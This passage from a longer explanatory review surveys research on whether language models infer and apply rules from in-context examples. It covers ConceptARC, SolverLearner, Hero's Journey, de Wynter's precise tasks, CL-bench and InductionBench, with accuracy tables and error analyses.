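A model sometimes uses a different rule from the one the experimenter intended. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) asked three reasoning models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to solve 480 grid puzzles and state the rule for each. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC organised around concepts such as "inside and outside".

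In one puzzle, the input is a row of colours and the output is the colour in the middle. The prompt represents colours as arbitrary numbers. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fits the demonstrations and happens to give the right output for the test grid, but it ignores position. It resembles the grue-like rules discussed earlier, and the model will give a wrong answer whenever the number it selects is not the one in the middle.

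With the grids written as text, o3 got 77% of the outputs right at medium reasoning effort. People, who saw the grids as pictures, got 73%. But the best models' rules captured the intended concept considerably less often than people's did. Beger and colleagues also found that the models' outputs matched their stated rules in more than 90% of the cases they examined, whether or not the output was correct.

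So the gap between stated rules and answers in MIRAGE doesn't appear in every model, since these reasoning models seem to apply the rules they state. Their correct answers can still be misleading, because each puzzle in Beger and colleagues' test had only one test grid. A rule based on accidental features will sometimes give the right answer for one grid, but it is much less likely to do so for ten.

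### When one demonstration decides

A model may also have a default rule that it uses when the demonstrations leave a choice open. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, designed prompts in which all the demonstrations except one fit two rules. For example:

- aa gives aaaa
- hh gives hhhh
- vvv gives vvvvv

The first two examples fit both "add two letters" and "double the number of letters". The third fits only "add two letters", since doubling would give six letters, so the answer for a new input i should be iii. Other tasks contrasted rules based on the third letter of a string with rules based on the odd one out, or rules based on the tense of a verb with rules based on whether the sentence began with "The".

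Ye and colleagues then left out the demonstration that decided between the two rules. Without it, Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, strongly preferred "third letter" to "odd one out". It got 98% of the items right when the experimenters' rule was "third letter" and 0.5% when it was "odd one out", whereas a model with no preference should get about half right in each case. An experimenter who tested only "third letter" would have seen almost perfect scores and might have credited the model with using evidence that wasn't in the prompt. For adding and doubling, the preference was weaker, at 34.5% and 65.5%.

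The team's main question was whether input attribution, a family of methods for measuring how much each part of a prompt contributes to an answer, can identify the deciding demonstration. One of these methods, input erasure, removes one demonstration e from the prompt X and measures the change in the probability q of the answer y:

S(e) = q(y | X) − q(y | X without e)

Ye and colleagues also subtracted the same change for the answer that the other rule would give. This method should work well, because the task has no definite answer without the deciding demonstration. On adding and doubling, it ranked that demonstration first in 92% of cases with Gemma-2-2B. On the three tasks where the model almost always defaulted to one rule, the method did so in only 50% to 56% of cases.

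The model's default rule explains most of the difference. Each of the two rules was correct in half of the prompts. When the correct rule was also the default, the model gave the right answer with or without the deciding demonstration, so erasing that demonstration changed little. The models had extra training on these tasks, and the analysis covered only questions they answered correctly. Even so, many of their correct answers did not depend on the one demonstration that justified them.

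### Right rules, badly applied

Qiu and colleagues approached the problem from the other side, by taking the job of applying the rule away from the model. Their main experiments used GPT-4 in its 2023 version, so the scores are now of historical interest. They had the model search for rules in a loop:

1. **Propose.** The model sees the demonstrations and writes several candidate rules.
2. **Select.** A program, which the paper calls a symbolic interpreter, applies every candidate to the demonstrations. The candidate that gets the most of them right goes forward.
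3. **Refine.** If that rule fails on some demonstrations, the model sees them again with the expected outputs and the outputs its rule gave. It then writes new candidates.

The loop stops when a rule fits all the demonstrations or after a fixed number of rounds. The program then applies the final rule to the test items without access to the demonstrations, so the written rule has to contain everything needed.

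There were four datasets. In ACRE, the model has to work out which objects set off a machine. MiniSCAN requires it to translate commands made of invented words into sequences of colours, and a word may stand for a colour or for an operation on other parts of the command. The List Functions tasks use rules such as "take the first item", and MiniARC consists of puzzles on grids of five by five cells. The table compares direct answering with up to three rounds of five candidate rules, in per cent correct:

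| Dataset | Raw: direct | Raw: refined rules | Task: direct | Task: refined rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 64.0 | 82.5 | 28.0 | 59.0 |
| MiniSCAN | 61.7 | 93.3 | 0.0 | 85.0 |
| List Functions | 65.1 | 71.2 | 39.6 | 61.2 |
| MiniARC | 33.1 | 18.7 | 13.8 | 14.6 |

On MiniSCAN, GPT-4 translated most commands correctly when it answered directly, but it never translated every command in a task correctly. When the program applied GPT-4's refined rules, it got every command right on 85% of tasks. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the refinement loop had more attempts and outside help. But taking the most common of five sampled direct answers still left task accuracy at zero.

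Qiu and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to apply the same refined rules itself. Its accuracy on MiniSCAN fell from above 80% to almost zero. Scores also fell on the other datasets, but the problem was especially severe on MiniSCAN, where applying the rules means carrying out nested operations. Chain-of-thought prompting did not close the gap. GPT-4 could therefore write a correct set of rules without being able to follow it reliably.

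On MiniARC, direct answering had higher raw accuracy than the refined rules, 33.1% against 18.7%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some of these puzzles depend heavily on matching visual patterns, which are hard to put into a rule. But the refined rules were slightly ahead in task accuracy. Direct answering seems to have produced many correct grids on puzzles that it could not solve consistently.

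When a rule failed during the loop, GPT-4 tended to add an exception instead of starting again. In one case it first proposed removing the number 2 from the list, then changed this to removing 6 if the list contains it and otherwise removing 2. Such a patched rule can fit every demonstration and still be wrong. On MiniSCAN, task accuracy was also lower with five candidate rules per round (85%) than with one (95%), possibly because selecting among more candidates favours rules that fit the demonstrations too closely.

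Beger and colleagues later found that reasoning models often stated the right rule but failed to apply it. When the models were given the grids as images, without programming tools, their accuracy was only about 4% to 7%, yet a substantial share of their stated rules captured the intended concept. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they couldn't produce the right output even when their rule was correct. With Python tools and medium reasoning effort, o3 reached 29%.

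### Letting code apply the rule

*Inductive or Deductive?* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a simpler method of this kind, called SolverLearner. The model writes a Python function from the demonstrations, and a computer runs it on the test items, so the score should reflect only how well the model found the rule.

One task was to add two-digit numbers in an unknown base. In base 8, for example, each place is worth eight times the one to its right, so 76 + 76 = 174. The 6s add up to twelve, which leaves a 4 and carries one eight. The model therefore needs only this sum to identify the base. GPT-4 scored as follows, in per cent correct:

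| Method | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base stated, no examples | 60.0 | 69.7 | 99.9 | 55.1 | 81.9 |
| Eight examples, base not stated | 25.5 | 26.8 | 54.5 | 26.4 | 43.1 |
| Eight examples, model writes a program | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Cheng and colleagues concluded that applying rules is harder for language models than finding them. Their direct evidence that applying rules is hard came from giving GPT-3.5 a program for base-8 addition and asking it to work out the results itself. It got 39.8% right, while Python made no mistakes running the same program.

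But mistakes in applying the rule can't explain all of GPT-4's errors. It got 60% of the base-8 sums right when the prompt stated the base, and 57.6% when the prompt also included eight examples. When the prompt gave the examples but not the base, it got only 25.5% right, although the sums were no harder. GPT-4 could evidently work out the base when it wrote a program, but when it answered without one, it often failed to work out the base or to use it.

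Some other comparisons are harder to interpret. In a task about the positions of objects in a room, GPT-4 scored 11.9% without examples, even with ordinary compass directions, and 100% with eight examples. It surely knew the compass directions already, so the examples probably showed it which coordinates the experimenters expected. The low score is therefore weak evidence about its ability to apply rules.

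Weaker models often failed to find the rule. GPT-3.5's programs were correct on 57.1% of sums in base 8 and 9.5% in base 11. Claude 3 Sonnet is another case of a model giving correct answers without stating a correct rule. It got 26.9% of the base 8 sums right when it answered directly from the examples, but the programs it wrote got none right.

Cheng and colleagues chose tasks in which only one function fits the examples, and they acknowledge that the method depends on a narrow range of possibilities. They told the model in the prompt that the numbers were in an unknown base, so it only had to choose a base. Without that hint, it would have had to choose among all the rules that turn 76 and 76 into 174. The perfect scores are therefore strong evidence that GPT-4 could choose among familiar rules, but weaker evidence that it could propose unfamiliar ones.

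### A game with hidden rules

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) introduced Hero's Journey, a text-based game that tests whether a model can find a rule, state it and act on it. The player has to defeat a guardian, and what this requires depends on the guardian's class and role. The demonstrations are records of earlier adventures, mixed with four irrelevant ones. In half of the tasks, the hidden rule determines which item to buy. In the other half, it determines which extra step to take, when to take it, or how often.

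The rules take four forms, here illustrated with items:

- **Additive.** Class and role each contribute a number, and the sum is the size of the weapon. A ranger contributes 2 and a berserker 1, so a ranger who is also a berserker requires size 3.
- **Compositional.** Class determines the size and role determines the colour.
- **Conditional.** Class determines whether the role controls the size or the colour.
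- **Override.** Class determines the size, except that one particular role always requires the same weapon.

The demonstrations always contain enough information to identify the rule, given that form. Suppose a ranger-prophet needs size 4, a ranger-berserker size 3 and a merchant-prophet size 3. Changing "prophet" to "berserker" lowers the size by one, so a merchant-berserker must need size 2. If the only demonstrations were the ranger-prophet and the merchant-berserker, they would have no word in common, and the size for a ranger-berserker could not be determined. Zheng and colleagues call the smallest amount of evidence that is enough to identify the rule the "identifiability threshold".

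They scored each model on how efficiently it won and on how well it could state the rule. If trying every possibility would take n attempts and the player succeeds on attempt t, then

efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

A game won on the first attempt scores 1 for efficiency, and one won on the last attempt scores 0. The final efficiency score is the average for games won, multiplied by the share of games won. Another language model marked the stated rules from 0 to 2, and those marks are rescaled here to between 0 and 1. Its marks agreed with those of two human judges about as well as the judges agreed with each other.

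The table shows the scores of people and GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest of the six models on average. The "random" column, calculated from the formula, shows the average efficiency of a player who tries the possibilities in random order and always finishes.

| Hidden rule | Random: efficiency | GPT-OSS-120B: efficiency | GPT-OSS-120B: stating rule | People: efficiency | People: stating rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
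| Item, additive | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Item, compositional | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Item, conditional | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Item, override | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Step, additive | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Step, compositional | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Step, conditional | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Step, override | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

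Averaged over the eight tasks, people scored 13 percentage points higher than GPT-OSS-120B on efficiency and 30 points higher on stating the rule, but the results varied widely by task. The model was more efficient than people on additive and compositional items, but did little better than random trial on conditional items and additive steps. On compositional steps, it could partly state the rule but almost never won efficiently.

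The human figures are rough because only seven people took part and each played one version of each task, while the models played twenty. People also lost efficiency by mistyping names or going to the wrong place, so their scores may understate how well they knew the rules. The models were handicapped too, because Zheng and colleagues limited their output to 512 tokens, which is very little for a reasoning model.

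Scores for stating a rule and for acting on it were correlated, more strongly in people (rank correlation 0.85) than in models (0.54). For models, the correlation was 0.72 on items but only 0.36 on steps, where it could have been due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Flash had an efficiency of 0.60 on override items even though its stated rules scored zero.

Zheng and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations they gave GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4-mini to see what the models were relying on. On several tasks, efficiency rose until there were enough demonstrations to identify the rule, then levelled off when there were twice as many. This is what we would expect if the models were using the demonstrations to find the rule, since a general benefit from longer prompts would have continued past that point.

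On conditional items, by contrast, efficiency peaked when the demonstrations were still insufficient and then fell as more were added. It closely followed the success rate of picking at random among the items in the demonstrations. A random pick is right half the time if the right item is one of two in the prompt, but only a sixth of the time if it is one of six. Adding demonstrations therefore makes copying less successful, even though it gives more evidence about the rule.

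Copying can't help with compositional items, because the size and colour that the new guardian requires never appear together in a demonstration. Both models still had efficiencies above 0.9 on this task. This is the study's best evidence that a model can work out a rule and use it on a new case.

### People also use rules they can't state

English speakers say "a big red ball", not "a red big ball", but few could explain the rule for ordering adjectives. Like Valiant's example of recognising a table, this suggests that a model may have found a rule even if it describes the rule poorly.

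Putting a rule into words may also lose information. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) tested models on puzzles that require inferring a rule from pairs of expressions in different languages. The models often scored lower when they wrote down a rule and repeatedly revised it using feedback than when they were given only the puzzle. The paper attributes this partly to "lossy compression", the loss of subtle details each time a model rewrites its insight as a rule.

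How good a rule seems also depends on the judge's standards. Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-4's rules for lists were often as good as people's or better, but its rules for grids were long and hard to follow. For one grid puzzle, a person wrote that the object should drop and that any full row should then disappear. Another person understands this at once, perhaps from playing Tetris, but a program would have to define what counts as an object and which way is down.

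The human results from Hero's Journey suggest that the objection has limits. People who failed to identify the rule generally couldn't complete the task efficiently, so they don't seem to have been following rules that they couldn't put into words. This evidence is limited, since there were only seven participants and such puzzles encourage conscious reasoning more than ordinary speech does. Still, the puzzles resemble the tasks in this debate much more than everyday grammar does.

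Some tests avoid the problem because they don't require the model to describe the rule. A model that follows a rule it can't state should still succeed on inputs far from the demonstrations, in a new format and on every test item. Models in the MIRAGE experiments did worse when the inputs were further from the demonstrations or the format changed, and the models Mondorf and colleagues tested rarely got all ten grids right. Qiu and colleagues found that longer lists hurt GPT-4's direct answers more than they hurt the results when a program applied its stated rules. Being unable to state a rule can't explain these failures, though mistakes in applying it might explain some of them.

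There is also evidence that models use rules they don't state. When Mondorf and colleagues examined the internal activations of models solving grid puzzles, they found that tasks clustered by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, even when the detailed rules differed greatly. The models seem to represent the kind of change a puzzle requires, regardless of what they write about it. On compositional items in Hero's Journey, GPT-5.4-mini had an efficiency of 0.93 but scored only 0.60 for stating the rule. It probably had the rule in a form it could use but described it badly.

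## How well do models do when only an exact answer counts?

A model that is nearly always right at each step of a task can still often get the whole task wrong. Suppose a task takes eight steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all eight right with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. With sixty steps, that probability falls to 5%. To get all sixty right 95% of the time, the model would need to be 99.91% accurate on each step.

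Real errors are seldom independent. With eight steps, the share of tasks completed without error could be anywhere from 60%, if no task contains two errors, to 95%, if all the errors fall in the same few tasks. Unless errors cluster in a few tasks, long tasks that need an exact answer require near-perfect accuracy at each step, because a single error makes the output wrong.

Yes/no tasks hide some of this, because two errors can cancel out. Take a model that decides whether a string of n digits contains an even number of zeros, and suppose it misreads each digit with probability e. Its answer is right whenever the number of misread digits is even, which has probability

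½ × (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ)

With 18 digits, the model has an 85% chance of answering correctly if it misreads 1% of them, but only a 58% chance if it misreads 5%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a model that reads 19 out of 20 digits correctly does only slightly better than guessing.

If errors accumulate, accuracy should fall as inputs get longer. *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (2025) reports this for rules that transform DNA sequences, such as reversing them. Models did fairly well on short sequences, but beyond a certain length they could no longer find and use the pattern.

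### De Wynter's nine tasks

De Wynter ran one of the largest studies of in-context learning on precise tasks, collecting 1.89 million predictions from each of four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5-MoE. Eight of his nine tasks have a yes/no answer. In the ninth, the model must calculate the balance left in a vending machine after a series of payments and purchases. The inputs contain as little ordinary language as possible, so the model must rely on the prompt. For example, the symbols in the reversal task include "chtte", "ltintprk" and a shrugging emoticon.

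The prompts contained 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 demonstrations. Some had nothing else, while others added a description of the task, the code that generated the strings, instructions that a model had optimised, or demonstrations with worked reasoning steps. De Wynter also gave each item the wrong label with a probability of 5%, to guard against memorised answers, so a model that follows the rule perfectly should score about 95%.

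In the table, the peak average is the highest average across the models, in per cent, for any combination of prompt style and number of demonstrations. It covers fewer than four models for reversal, stack and Hamiltonian paths because some prompts were too long. The last column gives the best result from three simple classifiers, where de Wynter tested them.

| Task | Question | Peak average | Best single model | Simple classifier |
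|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94 | 96 | 87 |
| Hamiltonian path | Does the path visit every point of the network exactly once? | 89 | 93 | – |
| Vending machine, check | Is the stated balance correct? | 81 | 94 | 84 |
| Parity | Is the number of zeros even? | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Maze, complete | Do the moves join the two parts of the path? | 77 | 83 | – |
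| Stack | Do the operations turn the first string into the second? | 73 | 92 | 72 |
| Maze, solve | Do the moves lead from the start to the exit? | 63 | 70 | – |
| Reversal | Is the second string the first one backwards? | 61 | 77 | 72 |
| Vending machine, sum | What is the balance? | 16 | 20 | – |

The wrong labels lower the scores slightly. On a yes/no task, a model that finds the true answer with probability a has an expected score of 0.95a + 0.05(1 − a). A score of 94% therefore corresponds to a true accuracy of about 99%, so the models had practically solved pattern matching. (GPT-4 Turbo's 96% is above the expected maximum of 95%, presumably because slightly fewer than 5% of the labels were wrong.) The average of 80% on parity corresponds to a true accuracy of 83%. A model with about a 1.1% chance of misreading each digit in an 18-digit string would do equally well. On reversal, 61%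 corresponds to 62%.

Models scored very differently on tasks that are similar in theory. Six of the nine tasks can be solved by a machine with a fixed amount of memory that reads its input once, symbol by symbol. For parity, the machine only needs to remember whether the number of zeros so far is even. Pattern matching and maze solving both belong to this group, but their peak averages are 31 percentage points apart. A model that had learned to imitate such machines in general should have done well on both.

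The simple classifiers were a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method and a small neural network, all with default settings. The best of them beat the language models' peak average on three of the five tasks de Wynter compared them on. But the best single language model beat the classifiers on every task except parity, where the small neural network reached the 95% cap.

The classifiers learned from 2,000 examples, 20 times as many as the longest prompts contained, but many of the prompts told the language models the rule, so each side had an advantage. The nearest-neighbour method scored 87% on pattern matching and 72% on both reversal and stack by comparing each input with stored examples. A language model could score in the seventies on these tasks in a similar way, without having found the rule.

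### What the demonstrations contributed

Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations. In seven of the nine tasks, average accuracy peaked at 50 or 100 demonstrations, and the differences between models and between prompt styles shrank as the number increased.

Part of this improvement came from better formatting. On the maze completion task, prompts with no description averaged 9% with two demonstrations and 77% with 100. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so with two demonstrations most of the answers can't have been in the required form. De Wynter counted such answers as errors. When he excluded them, average accuracy rose from 43% to 53% for prompts with only demonstrations, and from 46% to 56% for chain-of-thought. But the average gain from each increase in the number of demonstrations fell only from 5.4 to 4.7 percentage points, so the models were learning more than the format.

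What else did they learn? De Wynter replaced the task description with random words, a condition he calls "word salad", and left the demonstrations as they were. With few demonstrations, these prompts did very badly. With 50 or 100, they came close to the best prompts on four tasks:

| Task | Best prompt | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 80 | 80 |
| Pattern matching | 94 | 92 |
| Vending machine, check | 81 | 78 |
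| Maze, complete | 77 | 74 |
| Stack | 73 | 56 |
| Reversal | 61 | 51 |

A description made of random words can't convey the rule, so the labelled examples must have raised these scores above 50%. De Wynter concludes that the models exploit statistical features of the prompt and don't fully identify how the features of the data relate to each other. Reversal fits this explanation well. A model has to compare symbols at matching positions across the whole input to see whether one string mirrors another, and with random words the models did no better than guessing. Parity is harder to explain this way because no small group of digits reveals whether the total number of zeros is even, unless the process that generated the strings left some other clue.

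In another test, GPT-4o saw demonstrations that all had the same label, which carry much less information about what separates the two classes. Yet without a description, it averaged 48% across the different numbers of demonstrations, compared with 47% when the prompt contained both labels. Both averages include many badly formatted answers, but they suggest that GPT-4o made little use of the contrast between the labels on most tasks.

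The peak scores are weaker evidence about induction than they appear, because in eight of the nine tasks they came from prompts with both demonstrations and instructions, and the instructions usually included the rule. In the parity task, for example, the instructions define the label as 1 if the number of zeros is even. A model given this prompt doesn't have to infer anything from the demonstrations, so its errors are mostly in applying the rule. Maze completion was the only task where demonstrations alone produced the highest average.

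### Changing the test distribution

The strings came from random processes in which each symbol has a certain probability of following the one before. De Wynter tested the models on strings from the same process as the demonstrations, and on four other sets for which he changed these probabilities but kept the rule the same. He measured the change by δ, the largest difference in any one probability, which was 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.65 or 0.85.

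He summarised the effect as a slope for each prompt style. Judging by the spread of the scores, the slope is the average change in percentage points from one test set to the next. Chain-of-thought had the steepest slope, at −1.4, and the other styles, excluding those with random words, had slopes between −0.4 and −0.5. Over the whole range, chain-of-thought therefore lost between five and six points on average, and the other styles lost about two. GPT-4o with chain-of-thought had a slope of −2.7, or a loss of about 11 points in total. Scores fell more on reversal than on any of the other eight tasks.

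The chain-of-thought result may be due to a limit on answer length. In several tasks, the shifted strings are also much longer. The average length rises from 40 characters to 179 in pattern matching, and from 86 to 567 in reversal. The worked example for pattern matching writes several short sentences about each character, which takes roughly 20 tokens per character. De Wynter limited chain-of-thought answers to 1,024 tokens, enough for only about 50 characters in this style, so a model that followed the example would often have run out of tokens before reaching its answer.

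De Wynter did not test this explanation, but two of his other results fit it. With five demonstrations, chain-of-thought averaged 24% on pattern matching, far below chance, so many of the outputs can't have contained a usable answer. When he excluded unusable answers from the scores, chain-of-thought's sensitivity to the shift became hard to see. The steep slope is therefore weak evidence that reasoning steps make a model depend more on its demonstrations.

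### How much of de Wynter's conclusion stands?

De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is not a robust form of learning, but this depends partly on how he defines learning. Unlike standard PAC learning, his definition also requires low error after a distribution shift, so it excludes learners that do badly only after a shift.

This matters less than it might seem, because the average losses under shift were small. Most of the gap between 61% on reversal and the cap of 95% must have existed without any shift. The models would also have failed the standard test on several of these tasks if the allowed error rate were low enough for precise work. His claim that they did poorly on some simple precise tasks therefore doesn't depend on his definition.

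A bigger limitation is the models' age, as all four date from 2023 or 2024. They could output only three tokens, except with chain-of-thought or automatic prompt optimisation, which left no room to work through a string of several hundred characters. De Wynter excluded reasoning models, but predicted that they would do better and still have trouble with complex tasks and shifted distributions.

Results on other tasks show how much this exclusion could matter. On the maths, science and coding problems in *OckBench* (2025), which don't test induction, GPT-5.5 scored 26% with reasoning switched off and 86% at medium reasoning effort. *MatheMagic* (2025) is closer to de Wynter's subject, since models have to infer altered rules of arithmetic from examples. With 512 examples, GPT-5 scored 87.2% and GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, scored 47.2%.

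De Wynter's scores are best read as measuring what models of that period could do with almost no room to reason. They show that a model could be given the rule for a simple task and 100 demonstrations, and still get a large share of the answers wrong.

### When the rule fills 77 pages

Many practical tasks have rules that would fill a manual, far longer than De Wynter's one-sentence rules. In *When does In-context Learning Fall Short and Why?*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied 18 "specification-heavy" tasks, which take people hours of training to master. In one, the model must find the events mentioned in a text and sort them into fixed types. The guidelines for people doing this run to 77 pages. The prompt covered the essentials in about 200 tokens, and most prompts also included eight demonstrations.

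Peng and colleagues compared the six models, which included GPT-4 and are now outdated, with the best earlier systems, nearly all of them much smaller models fine-tuned for one task. They used F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds, and each answer had to match the reference text exactly. GPT-4 did almost as well as the best fine-tuned system at rating the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale, with 58.0 against 59.8. But it scored less than half as much as the best earlier system on ten of the 18 tasks, including the event task with the 77-page guidelines (33.7 against 73.5).

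Peng and colleagues looked through samples of GPT-4's errors and proposed three causes.

- **Neglect of the context.** About 56% of the errors came from ignoring the text or overlooking a specific word in it. In one case, GPT-4 chose the wrong category for "John Deere 435" although the sentence called it a tractor. The team also took 50 items that GPT-4 had got right and changed a few words so that the correct answer changed. GPT-4 kept its old answer in 27 of them.
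- **A different understanding of the categories.** About 29% of the errors were of this kind. GPT-4 labelled 87% of the "transfer money" events as "transaction", a reasonable choice for anyone who hasn't read the guidelines.
- **Trouble with long texts.** On a task about relations between the people, places and things in a document, GPT-4's score fell from 35 to 5 as the text grew from 20 words to 200. Longer descriptions of the categories helped on only one of the five tasks where the team tried them.

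Fine-tuning closed most of the gap. It raised the score of FLAN-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, from 0.5 to 70.5 on the event task. Peng and colleagues concluded that the fault lay with in-context learning rather than the models. They blamed the data used to train models to follow instructions, which seldom included tasks with such complicated rules. To test this, they trained FLAN-UL2 on instructions for all the tasks except one, then tested it on that one. On a task with 66 types of names, it scored 38.7 without demonstrations, whereas before the training it had scored 1.8 with eight demonstrations.

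The second cause isn't really a failure of induction. Eight demonstrations and 200 tokens aren't enough to identify a rule that takes 77 pages to state, so even a perfect reasoner would have to guess where "transfer money" ends and "transaction" begins. Fine-tuning supplied the missing information through many labelled examples. The neglect of context is stronger evidence against the models, because in those cases the answer was in the text.

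### Rules in the context and laws in the data

Context windows are now long enough to hold an entire rulebook, so a model's mistakes can no longer be explained by its not having seen the rules. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how models perform in this situation with CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks based on 500 long contexts. Experts wrote the contexts to contain knowledge a model can't have from training, such as the legal system of a fictional country or the manual of an invented drone fleet. In a check without the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

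Each CL-bench task has a checklist of yes/no criteria, 16.6 on average, and a response that misses any of them earns nothing, as Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page also notes. In one task, a user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a function that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but its alternative plan left out the required request for airspace and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The response failed because it met only two of the four criteria.

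In February 2026, ten reasoning models solved 17.2% of CL-bench tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. A task counts as solved only if the response meets every criterion, so a model could score poorly even if its responses were mostly right and often useful. For example, a model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all of them on about a quarter of the tasks.

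Dou and colleagues sorted the contexts into four categories. Three are deductive, giving the model knowledge, rules or procedures to apply. The fourth, "empirical discovery and simulation", gives the model experimental data, observations or a simulated environment, and the model has to find the pattern itself. Models solved 11.8% of the tasks in this category on average, about 6 percentage points (or about a third) less than in the deductive categories. Results also varied more between runs.

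Factors other than induction may explain why these tasks are harder. The inductive contexts are the longest, averaging 16,700 tokens against 8,300 to 12,200 in the other categories, and all the models did worse as the input grew. The category also mixes different kinds of work. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks with experimental data, where the whole point is to find a law, which is more than its average in any of the deductive categories. It solved only 16.8% of those with observational data. On the other hand, the inductive tasks have the shortest checklists, averaging 13.7 criteria, which should have made them slightly easier to pass.

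Dou and colleagues also classified the errors, and a single response could contain several kinds. Of GPT-5.1's failures, 55% involved ignoring something in the context, 62% using it wrongly, and 35% breaking format instructions. More reasoning raised the share of tasks GPT-5.1 solved only slightly, from 21.2% at low effort to 23.7% at high effort, and in several subcategories it didn't help GPT-5.2 or even made it worse. GPT-5.2 also did worse overall than GPT-5.1, solving 18.1% of the tasks. Peng and colleagues had found that GPT-4's main problem was ignoring the context, and this was still common in these much stronger models more than two years later. By the end of 2026, they were no longer the strongest models available.

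### Rules that the examples are guaranteed to identify

In CL-bench, it is hard to tell whether a model failed to find a law or failed at something else. Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *InductionBench*, used artificial rules for which the examples provably contain enough information. The rules change or delete letters in a string, depending on nearby letters. Take the rule "a becomes b after b" and the string baa. There are two ways to read it:

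- If "after b" refers to the original string, the result is bba. The second letter changes because it follows a b, but the last letter follows an a.
- If it refers to the output so far, the result is bbb. By the time we reach the last letter, the one before it has already become b.

InductionBench includes both kinds and a third that works from right to left. Difficulty depends mainly on the window size k, the number of neighbouring letters that matter, counting the one that changes. In this example, k is 2.

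For each kind of rule, a known set of examples singles out the right rule, and an algorithm can find that rule in a reasonable number of steps. If the rule refers to the original string, the set consists of all strings of up to k letters. With two letters and k = 2, six examples are enough: a, b, aa, ab, ba and bb. With four letters and k = 4, the set has 340 examples. The prompt also gives the kind of rule, the alphabet and k, so it specifies the possible rules and contains enough information to identify the right one.

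The model has to state the rules, and a program checks whether they reproduce every example in the prompt. Hua and colleagues call the success rate "compatibility". They also measured recall, the share of the true rules that the model found, and precision, the share of its stated rules that were true. The table shows results for a hard setting with four letters, k = 4, twice the necessary number of examples, and three rules to find, all of which refer to the original string.

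| Model | Recall | Precision | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| o1-mini | 37 | 22 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 73 | 60 | 10 |

The reasoning model o3-mini found almost three quarters of the rules, but got everything right in only one set out of ten. If it had an independent 73% chance of finding each rule, it would have found all the rules in about four sets out of ten. False rules probably account for the rest of the shortfall, since four in ten of the rules it stated were wrong. For the other two kinds of rule, its compatibility was 10% and 30%, and every other model scored zero. Each figure is based on only ten sets of rules, so small differences mean little.

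In easier settings, with k = 2, o3-mini reproduced all the examples in 80% to 100% of cases. Its overall score on InductionBench therefore depends heavily on how much weight each setting gets. The official ranking weights each setting by the number of possible letter combinations, so the hardest settings count most, and o3-mini scores 5.69%. Using the logarithm of those weights raises its score to 33.93% on the same results. The 5.69% is not the share of simple rules that o3-mini can find.

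When models missed a rule, they had usually found nothing like it. The next most common error was a rule that was too general. When they had the right condition, they usually had the right change too. This suggests that the main difficulty was proposing the right candidates. But the models could also have done more checking, because they gave rules that examples in the prompt refuted.

Hua and colleagues found that compatibility fell steeply as they added new examples beyond the necessary set, and was close to zero at four or five times the necessary number, although more evidence should never make a rule harder to identify. Repeating the same examples reduced compatibility much less, so the length of the prompt can't be the main reason. They take the drop as a sign that the models weren't reasoning inductively in any robust way. But the models may have been unable to keep track of so many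 different cases at once, which would also be hard for a person working without paper.

These results date from early 2025, when o3-mini was new. *PBEBench* (2026) tests stronger models on related problems, inspired by historical linguistics, in which the solver must find a series of string changes and their correct order. Models that wrote long chains of thought did far better than those that did not. But GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b solved fewer than 5% of hard problems with long series of changes, even with a lot of extra computation. For comparison, a model with an independent 74% chance of finding each of ten changes would find all ten about 5% of the time.

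## Do more examples make the behaviour exact?

More examples usually make a model more accurate, but accuracy often levels off well below 100%. An improvement doesn't necessarily mean the model is reasoning inductively, because an extra example can help in other ways.

### What an extra demonstration can do

Take the earlier prompt with "[2, 5, 9] gives 2" and "[1, 8, 4] gives 1", which fits both "first" and "smallest", and the new input [8, 2, 5]. Further demonstrations can

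- show the output format, for example that the answer is a bare number and not a list. The first two have already done this.
- rule out a competing rule. "[6, 3, 7] gives 6" excludes "smallest".
- supply a nearer case to copy. "[8, 2, 6] gives 8" is almost the same as the new input, so copying its output gives the right answer.

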